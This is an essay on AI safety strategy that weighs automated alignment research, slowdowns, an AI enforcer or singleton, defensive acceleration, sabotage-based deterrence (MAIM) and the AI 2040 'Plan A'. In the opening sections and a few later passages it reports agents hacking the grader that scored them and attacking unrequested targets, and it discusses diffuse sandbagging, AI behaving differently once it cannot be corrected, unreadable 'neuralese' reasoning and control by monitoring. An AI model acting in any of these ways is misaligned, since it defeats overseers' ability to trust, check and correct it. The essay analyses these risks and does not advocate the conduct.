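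Reading 9.2 million records at five minutes each would take one person about 380 working years, so only AI could have done the second search in a few weeks. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents hid the missing records, and the mistake looks like an ordinary gap in coverage. But it was discovered through an outside request rather than the AI search. The search did find four known incidents again, but that is little evidence of how many unknown ones it would miss.

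Work that nobody can easily check is much harder to delegate. The most important question in alignment is how a system would behave if it really could seize power, and no experiment can safely create that situation. If people rely on an AI's research to answer this question, they might reward work that looks convincing but is wrong, because the AI knows something about the work that they don't. The AI might also do excellent research while people can still correct it, then behave differently once they can't. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who tested his daughters' loyalty while he still held power.

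An AI could cause the first kind of failure without a secret plan. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the grader that scored them. An AI safety researcher that had the same habit would learn to produce whatever its reviewers approve of, and if the reviewers were other models trained in the same way, they might share its blind spots. Anthropic also considers the risk of what it calls "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many tasks so that no single failure stands out. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe. The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but can't count as independent evidence that Claude is safe.

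The circularity is therefore a matter of degree. Developers can gain justified trust through work they can check, then use the results to check somewhat harder work. They don't yet have a method for extending this to systems much more capable than themselves. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the field was unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if it had succeeded.

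### Whether a year or two is enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's timetable is far too short. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI doing safety research. The United States doesn't lead China by that many years, so such a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

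Lifland and Amodei partly have different targets in mind. In September, Amodei claimed that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, not that it would make the risk very small. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would be a great reduction but would still fall well short of existential security.

They also disagree about how much AI can speed up the research. The 2025 post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment might need 10 to 30 years of serial work, where each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers doesn't help. AI that thinks faster would shorten some of those steps, but perhaps not all. Suppose the problem would take people 20 years, and AI does three-quarters of the work ten times as fast but can't speed up the rest, such as people coming to understand the results. The work would then take six and a half years,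 and even infinitely fast AI would only cut that to five. If AI could speed up all of the work tenfold, it would take two years, which is roughly what Amodei has in mind. The figures from OpenAI and METR don't measure how much of alignment research AI can't speed up, and nobody else has measured it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if the fog never lifts. Amodei is betting that studying current models gradually improves visibility, so a slower driver will see the edge in time.

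Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but disagrees with people who would all but abandon technical work to campaign for restraint. His reason is that making automated alignment researchers safe seems worth a great deal of effort, even if alignment turns out to be hard. However, a company acting alone can slow down without falling behind only while it is ahead of its rivals.

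## One country or coalition that leads and enforces safety

A developer with a long enough lead could slow down and also use its more advanced AI to stop dangerous projects everywhere else. On this view, the world becomes safe when one country or coalition reaches advanced AI first, makes its own systems safe, and then prevents anyone else from building unsafe ones. For people who doubt that governments could ever negotiate a moratorium, the plan's main attraction is that rivals don't have to agree to anything beforehand.

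### Russell's plan for the atomic bomb

The argument is older than AI. Shortly after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and armed forces to guard it. Russell thought the United States, then the only nuclear power, could insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and in countries that joined it in a close military alliance, so his plan didn't rely on countries agreeing to it. He accepted that this might mean fighting, writing in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief".

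Albert Einstein called this kind of policy preventive war and rejected it. No military leader had suggested that the United States could make the Soviet Union surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia that would bring heavy losses. Even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. Einstein preferred to work towards a world government and to live with an armed peace if the Soviet bloc refused to join.

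The United States tried a milder approach in 1946, when it offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international agency under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949, so the four-year American lead produced no lasting control over the technology.

Einstein objected partly because the bomb could destroy cities but couldn't govern a country afterwards. Advanced AI might be more useful for governing, and a large enough technological lead might let one country disarm the others with little bloodshed. But AI is harder to monopolise in other ways. Katzke and Bullock point out that a thief can copy a trained model, and that a country racing to build AI has to worry that the AI will pursue goals of its own, which was never a concern with the bomb.

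### Turning a lead into enforcement

A country or coalition first has to get ahead, by doing better research, buying more chips or keeping chips from its rivals. It then uses some of its lead to work on safety instead of further capability, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A cautious leader can do this without anyone else's consent, though its lead may be short if everybody else is racing. With whatever lead remains, it finds dangerous projects elsewhere and stops them, by force or by what Katzke and Bullock call "superintelligent diplomacy". Somebody then has to control the enforcer for as long as the danger lasts.

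The more of its lead a country or coalition uses for safety work, the less time it has left for enforcement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes how a short lead could be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, then three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would have superintelligence three months before its nearest rival had AI that did most of its own improvement.

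The leader in that example never stops to work on safety. If it paused for four months of its six-month lead and the rival didn't, it would reach superintelligence only two months before the rival, whose AI would already be doing most of the work of improving itself. The leader would have to find and shut down the rival project within those two months, using a system it had just built.

If enforcement worked, everyone except the enforcer would live under something close to a permanent moratorium. But at least one powerful AI system would exist, and the world's safety would depend on it.

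### Who would do the enforcing

Bostrom describes the most general version in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave people free to run most of their own affairs. It could also end arms races and solve other problems that independent states can't.

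A singleton could also come from an agreement between rival powers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers powers that already have advanced AI and want an agency to enforce their treaties. He thinks such an agency would have to be "a global superintelligent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Its builders might be superintelligent, which would give them a better chance of designing it well. This route doesn't help with the dangerous period before anyone has such AI.

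Samuel Hammond uses "AI Leviathan" as a warning in his series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). If cheap AI lets a few people do great harm, frightened governments may turn to total surveillance. If governments fail to adapt at all, they may lose most of their functions, including security, to private organisations. Hammond hopes for a "constrained AI Leviathan" between these extremes, but the third part of the series leaves its design for a later instalment. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) make a similar distinction between a "despotic" and an "absent" Leviathan in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.

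Katzke and Bullock develop a theory of victory in which advanced AI enforces a monopoly on advanced AI. It builds on the "bounded leviathan", an enforcer that humanity could still control, which they credit to Hammond. Hammond is mostly concerned with how a free country can govern itself once AI is everywhere.

A US national project would be closer to Russell's plan. The American government would race to build advanced AI and then take control of AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this scenario from earlier accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei. A single project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But to succeed, it would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, overcome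 any limits in hardware or software, keep its AI under control, turn a technical lead into decisive power, and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher consider the plan too dangerous because it carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule.

In October 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI before autocracies did. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), the coalition would offer autocracies the benefits of AI if they agreed not to attack democracies, and would use military AI as a deterrent. It would also use AI to get information past censors, in the hope that people in those countries would eventually bring about democratic reform themselves. This is incomplete as a safety plan, because a country can keep a promise not to attack and still lose control of an AI system.

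Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lasting democratic lead over China, which falls short of a singleton. The lead would come from tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones. *2028* rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach human-level general AI would gain irreversible dominance.

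### When an enforcer is a better bet than a moratorium

Katzke and Bullock's rule for choosing between the two is that an AI Leviathan isn't worth it if the first powerful system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. With invented numbers, if the first system has a 30% chance of pursuing bad goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding, the Leviathan isn't worth it.

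This rule looks like a mistake, because it compares one plan's chance of failure with the other's chance of success when it should compare their chances of success. On those numbers, the Leviathan could have up to a 70% chance of working, against 20% for the moratorium. Katzke and Bullock are still right that the case for an enforcer gets weaker as alignment looks harder or a moratorium looks more achievable.

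The 70% is much too high because alignment isn't the only thing that has to go right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader has a 60% chance of getting far enough ahead without a war. If it does, there is a 70% chance that its AI is aligned, and if the AI is aligned, a 70% chance that the people in charge use it well. The plan then has about a 29% chance of working, which is still higher than 20%.

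But a failed moratorium may leave other options open, whereas a misaligned superintelligence probably wouldn't. If things still have a 15% chance of going well after a moratorium fails, trying the moratorium first has a 32% chance of success (20% plus 15% of the remaining 80%). The two plans then differ by only three percentage points, and nobody can check the guesses that determine which is better.

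### The size of the American lead

Most estimates put the American lead over China at several months. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Experts put the lead at a few months in January 2026, when President Trump said the United States led "by a lot" (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*). Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months".

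Stanford's AI Index suggests a smaller gap (Fortune, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, 2026). On Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from anonymous models, the top American model scored 1,503 in March and the top Chinese model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Scores that far apart are usually taken to mean that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a slim advantage, but people's preferences between chatbot answers may be a poor guide to which model would be better at automating AI research.

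All these estimates predate most of the acceleration that Amodei noticed from about the summer of 2026. They also rely largely on publicly released models, so the true lead could be quite different. The gap in chip production is a reason to expect the lead to grow. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon.

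Even that may be too short. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, which is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for. A leader that used all of it for safety work would have no lead left for enforcement. Today's lead is perhaps seven months, which is less than even the one year at the low end of Amodei's range.

Ordinary safety measures use up much less of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule hands victory to China. It doesn't cover how much of the lead the United States would lose in a long pause on its own, because most advocates of a pause want other countries to join.

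### Mistakes, power grabs and rivals

Bostrom warned in 2005 that a singleton could lock in a mistake, because "all the eggs are in one basket." When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave or see that there are better ways to live, and other countries can overtake it. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

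Hammond's answer is to keep the enforcer bounded so that people can correct it. This makes it less likely to lock in its designers' errors. Bostrom adds that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. But Katzke and Bullock note that malicious or unwise people could use human control of the enforcer to undermine enforcement.

Those people might also use it to take power for themselves. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns of a "surprise seizure of power" and gives the example of a drone army that obeys illegal orders trained soldiers might refuse. He would make autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. In January 2026 he had argued that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder. Rules like these have to be in place before a government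 gains its advantage, because afterwards it may be able to ignore them.

The magazine Current Affairs objects to the entente's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, citing recent American aggression abroad. Anthropic's own argument about China supports part of this objection. Anthropic says that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for human enforcers, and that AI may remove this limit. AI would remove it for an elected government too, so the entente depends on its members staying democratic while holding more power than any government has had before.

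Rivals may not wait to find out. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and thinks it works against American security. Anthropic counters that a close race would be worse, because companies in the US and China would feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

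A large lead may well make China more willing to talk, but China would also have to believe the promises made to it. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a trick. An entente that promised to share the benefits of AI once it had military superiority would need at least as much trust from China.

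China may not be in the same race. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build human-level general AI. If so, an open American bid for worldwide control could give them a reason to change that goal or to attack the American project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to such a bid with preventive sabotage.

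## Several powers kept safe by defence and deterrence

If no country dominates, several governments and many companies may hold advanced AI. Some people would make that world safe through defence, by getting protective technology in place before dangerous technology arrives. Others would rely on deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. Both plans assume that no single power gets far ahead, so a policy that helps one country win a race may be worth less under either plan. Delaney and colleagues give the example of widening the American lead over China, which looks less valuable to people who want to preserve a balance of power.

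### Getting protective technology first

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version of the defensive plan in ancient China. During the Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi helped cities under attack and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories, but they could influence which technologies came first. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while holding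 back biological weapons.

Advanced AI is partly an exception to Bostrom's premise, because it currently depends on chips from a few very large factories. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and because superintelligence could help defend against self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people who use his principle today would reject that conclusion. Somebody who fears AI more than nanotechnology can use the same principle to argue for delaying AI.

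In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start from the example of low-emission technologies, which can limit climate change. They propose advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes for risky ones. For AI, these might be software that blocks cyberattacks, a better alignment method, and a narrow model that designs drugs but can do little else. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Software that finds security flaws is a difficult case because it helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair a system or to break into it.

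Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, built a political programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, on this idea. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when attack is easy, people live in constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power. He distrusts central control partly because central authorities can themselves be the source of risk, and cites the years it took the World Health Organization to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

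### A pandemic, step by step

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media has helped stop two earlier threats, but this virus gets further. Within a day of scientists identifying its genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Meanwhile, air filters remove much of the virus from buildings. People put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. About 60% of people do this, and two months later the pandemic is over.

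An invented example shows how the layers work together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If 60% of people also follow the rules and each of them passes on 70% fewer infections, the figure falls by another 42%, to 0.87. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 250 new cases, compared with about 58,000 with filters alone. The rules alone wouldn't be enough either, because each case would lead to 1.74 more.

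Filters work even against a virus that nobody has identified yet, but people have to install them in most of the world's buildings beforehand, which could take decades.

### Resilience on a slower forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society probably does have decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform the economy because businesses and institutions had to change how they worked. They expect the same delay with AI even if the underlying methods improve quickly, and they expect people to stay in control.

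Their main policy is resilience, which means making society able to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because that would create single points of failure. They would also put most defences against misuse outside the AI model. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for an advertisement or a scam, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

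BlueDot Impact assigns the essay alongside *Radical Optionality*, a strategy for people who don't know what kind of future they face, and notes that the two lead to similar policies despite very different forecasts. This agreement is a point in favour of resilience. Faster progress in AI research, such as METR measured at Anthropic, doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is mostly about adoption. But slow adoption may hurt defenders more than attackers, because a hospital can take years to replace its old computers, while a criminal group can use a new model the day it comes out.

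### Whether attackers have the advantage

AI can already carry out cyberattacks with little human direction. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that widely available, capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. The incidents show what attackers could do with AI, but attackers may not keep an advantage, since defenders can use the same models.

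In the long run, software could favour defenders. A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it and can send one repair to every customer. If a program has 200 serious flaws and the developer's AI finds 95% of them first, attackers have ten left to find. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful about critical infrastructure, such as power grids, where operators may leave old software unrepaired for years. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

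Defence looks harder in biology than in software, because nobody can send a vaccine to eight billion people the way a company sends out an update. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives a pessimistic view of defensive acceleration, mainly because some new technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Filters and masks may not prevent a terrible pandemic if large parts of the world go without them, but they could still prevent extinction, because a pathogen would have to get past even the best-protected communities to kill everyone.

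A misaligned superintelligence would be harder to defend against, because it could look for an attack nobody had prepared for. Any AI that ran the defences would also have to be trustworthy. Katzke and Bullock count AI-assisted safety research among the defensive technologies, so their version of the plan still needs somebody to solve the alignment problem.

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original essay was about time. Defensive technology might be enough if strong AI were 50 years away, but it could be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. He would start with liability rules and, if those weren't enough, would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would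 cover every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't exempt a favoured project.

Buterin therefore wants a way to slow AI even though he rejects deceleration as a general strategy. He thinks delay does great harm and that restraint can't last forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. These objections are much weaker against a pause of a year or two than against a permanent moratorium.

Katzke and Bullock think defensive acceleration would provide existential security if defence stayed ahead of offence indefinitely. They doubt this will happen by default, since profit-seeking companies have little reason to put defence first. Governments would have to fund defensive technology and perhaps prohibit some offensive technology. If the prohibition had to be international, it would face many of the same problems as a moratorium. They suggest the plan may work better as a complement to another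 theory of victory than alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their deterrence plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals. The rivals would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. The rivals would therefore rather sabotage the country's superintelligence project than let it finish.

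The danger sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. States would respond by escalating in steps:

1. They spy on the project to find out how far it has got and where it is weak.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by using an insider or hackers to spoil a training run.
3. They launch open cyberattacks, perhaps on the data centre's power or cooling.
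4. They strike the data centre physically.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down.

MAIM's name echoes mutually assured destruction, but states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and add that covert sabotage can deter even if the victim never finds out who did it.

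Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Some RAND researchers object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Bostrom made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 2002, writing that in an extreme case a country's decision to develop it without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression".

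The RAND group also doubts that the threat would deter anyone. It argues that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was sabotaged for refusing, so it may as well carry on. This is a good objection if giving in means abandoning AI altogether. But if rivals object only to fully automated research, a state can comply and keep the data centres and ordinary AI industry that it might lose by refusing. The threat then works only if rivals leave compliant projects alone and the state believes that they will.

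### What rivals must be able to see and hit

Deterrence needs each side to see roughly what the other is building and to be able to damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage the project. Information security helps almost every other plan, but too much of it would undermine deterrence. The two plans in this section can also conflict. If defensive acceleration makes software very hard to attack, it protects hospitals but also makes a rival's data centre harder to sabotage.

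Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a frontier project would be slow and expensive. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival that began moving everything into bunkers would also reveal its intentions.

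This is a fair description of the near term, but even partial hardening can be dangerous. If a project could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. A state that could no longer interfere quietly would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

Hidden projects are a separate problem, because satellites can detect a huge data centre but not the algorithmic progress that reduces how much compute a dangerous project needs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that watching rivals is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They would reduce the problem with inspections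 and chips that report their location.

Even a state with good spies needs to know what would justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives its author's personal views, argues that a rival can approach full automation in steps too small to justify one. OpenAI's figures show how this might look. Its agents' success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, and there is no obvious percentage at which China should decide to act. The essay also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need those inspections to know when to carry it out.

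Hendrycks and Khoja think a precise line is unnecessary. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The power grid comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a government would notice a blackout but might not notice that a rival had fully automated its AI research.

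### Whether the balance can last

Sabotage probably slows a determined project without ending it. A developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In the war games its author knows of, the United States and China often sabotage each other, and both keep going at a reduced speed. Even physical strikes had not yet halted AI development in any game the author had seen.

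Slower progress could still be very valuable. If rivals manage one successful attack every six months and each destroys three months of work, a project that needed two years would take four. *Against racing to AGI* also notes that deterrence slows both sides, unlike a race in which each side tries to delay only the other. MAIM is therefore a way to slow AI without an agreement, provided that sabotage doesn't start a war. Carlsmith sees some promise in it because it could arise from existing rivalries without much central coordination, but he thinks it looks "dangerously unstable".

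The longer deterrence has to last, the more likely it is to fail. With a 3% chance of breakdown each year, it would have an 86% chance of lasting five years but only a 22% chance of lasting 50. The yearly risk would probably rise as better algorithms made projects easier to hide and new weapons made them easier to protect. One reader of Katzke and Bullock's post argued that nobody can assume any balance among several AI powers will hold as machine intelligence increases, perhaps very rapidly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

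Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. In their view, rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to build one. The MIRI essay proposes a much earlier threshold, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, because these are easier to monitor. This would make the threat more credible but would also delay some useful AI. Another proposal, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, is that countries agree to build their data centres where others could destroy them if cooperation broke down.

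## An agreed slowdown that still leads to superintelligence

Rival powers could also agree to build superintelligence slowly while monitoring each other. The most detailed plan for this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

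Plan A is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the United States has unusually good judgement, but every other country follows its own interests, including by cheating. The story is therefore a useful test of whether the parts of the plan fit together, but poor evidence that anybody will adopt them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept.

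### Declaring the chips

The deal starts with the two governments telling each other where their AI chips are. The terms have to work even though neither trusts the other not to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how they could. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips check that new ones reach only licensed customers. Officials trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much power as a city. Both countries then move the chips into licensed sites that the other side can audit. According to the post, this would account for an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and the monitoring equipment would take an estimated one or two years to get ready.

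The deal mostly doesn't cover phones and laptops. A leading AI chip costs about $40,000, and many small chips are a poor substitute for one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

The obvious way to break the deal is a covert project to build the AI it forbids. The scenario's estimate is that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear proof. In the branch where China tries this, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for AI compute. The world had the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research.

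One reader did not understand why the covert project would need more than ten years to make the progress that an open race would make in one. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives most of the progress, and the covert project has about a two-hundredth of the compute that open research would have used. The ten-year estimate would be much too long if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with few chips.

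### Stopping, then resuming in public

Developers stop training new models for about six months in 2029 while the governments negotiate, though people can keep using existing models. A complete halt is fairly easy to check, because inspectors can count chips and visit sites without learning a rival's methods. Checking is harder once training resumes, because an inspector has to know what is happening inside the data centre to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

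Under the proposed Total Research Transparency, developers would publish nearly all their code, methods and experimental results, but keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in guarded data centres. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, separates the centres that train new models from those that only run approved ones for customers. In the training centres, weights and other sensitive data would go into a sealed database that no person can read. Nearly everything else would go into a second database, and anyone could request material from it. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the training centres and experiment on unfinished models, as the companies' own researchers do.

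To prevent theft, everything that leaves a training centre this way shares a connection of about one megabyte per second, and a public archive keeps a copy. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model over the network would take decades. At the full rate, though, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, so the estimate seems to assume very large models or a thief who gets only a small fraction of the connection. The public archive may matter more than the speed limit, although a thief could try to hide the weights in data that looks ordinary.

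The main reason for publishing so much is to help governments make better decisions. Officials would have to decide which capabilities and methods are too dangerous, and today the experts who know most about the latest systems work for the companies those officials would regulate. If the evidence is public, academics and competitors can find flaws in a company's argument that its model is safe. Publication also makes it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model, because outsiders can examine each step of its training.

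It should also weaken the race between companies. Current models do much of their reasoning in words, which people can monitor. A company might gain an advantage by letting its models reason in internal signals that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Each company has an incentive to work on this in case a competitor does. If competitors would see the results at once, the advantage would mostly disappear.

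The cost is that covert projects can read the research as well. The supplement gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
| --- | --- |
| Total Research Transparency | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers stay on site and can send nothing out | 14% |

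The authors say they aren't security experts, but they estimate that the middle arrangement gives up much of the public scrutiny and reduces leaks by only about 30%. They chose full publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. They also admit that companies, unable to hide the results, might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them.

### More chips, fewer new methods

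If most new methods will leak, it is safest to develop few of them. Under Plan A, governments therefore hold back algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through more compute. The world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

A covert project can copy published methods but not data centres. Extra compute also lets developers use very large models that reason in readable words, which reduces the need for neuralese. If something goes wrong, governments can destroy chips but can't erase researchers' knowledge of an algorithm.

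This is the purpose of Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running, somewhat like the weekly authorisations that Buterin proposed. If one side broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

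Dan Hendrycks complained that the scenario didn't credit Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence plan he published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. He had pointed this out before publication, and wrote that the omission "would constitute plagiarism in any other context". The scenario's authors called it an oversight and promised a footnote. The two ideas are closely related, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describes how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty, whereas under Plan A both sides deliberately build their data centres where the other can destroy them.

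The parts of Plan A depend heavily on one another. Publication is tolerable because governments limit new methods. That limit makes chips the main source of growth, and the growth in chips is tolerable because each side can destroy the other's chips. If one part failed, the others would be harder to sustain.

### From expert-level AI to superintelligence

In the mid-2030s, the governments pause again, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Developers then put millions or even billions of copies to work, above all on alignment. They don't assume the copies are trustworthy, so they keep them in data centres they can't escape, use models from other companies and countries to monitor them, and hire people to look for security weaknesses. Researchers call this approach control. It wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the governments pause before AI reaches that level.

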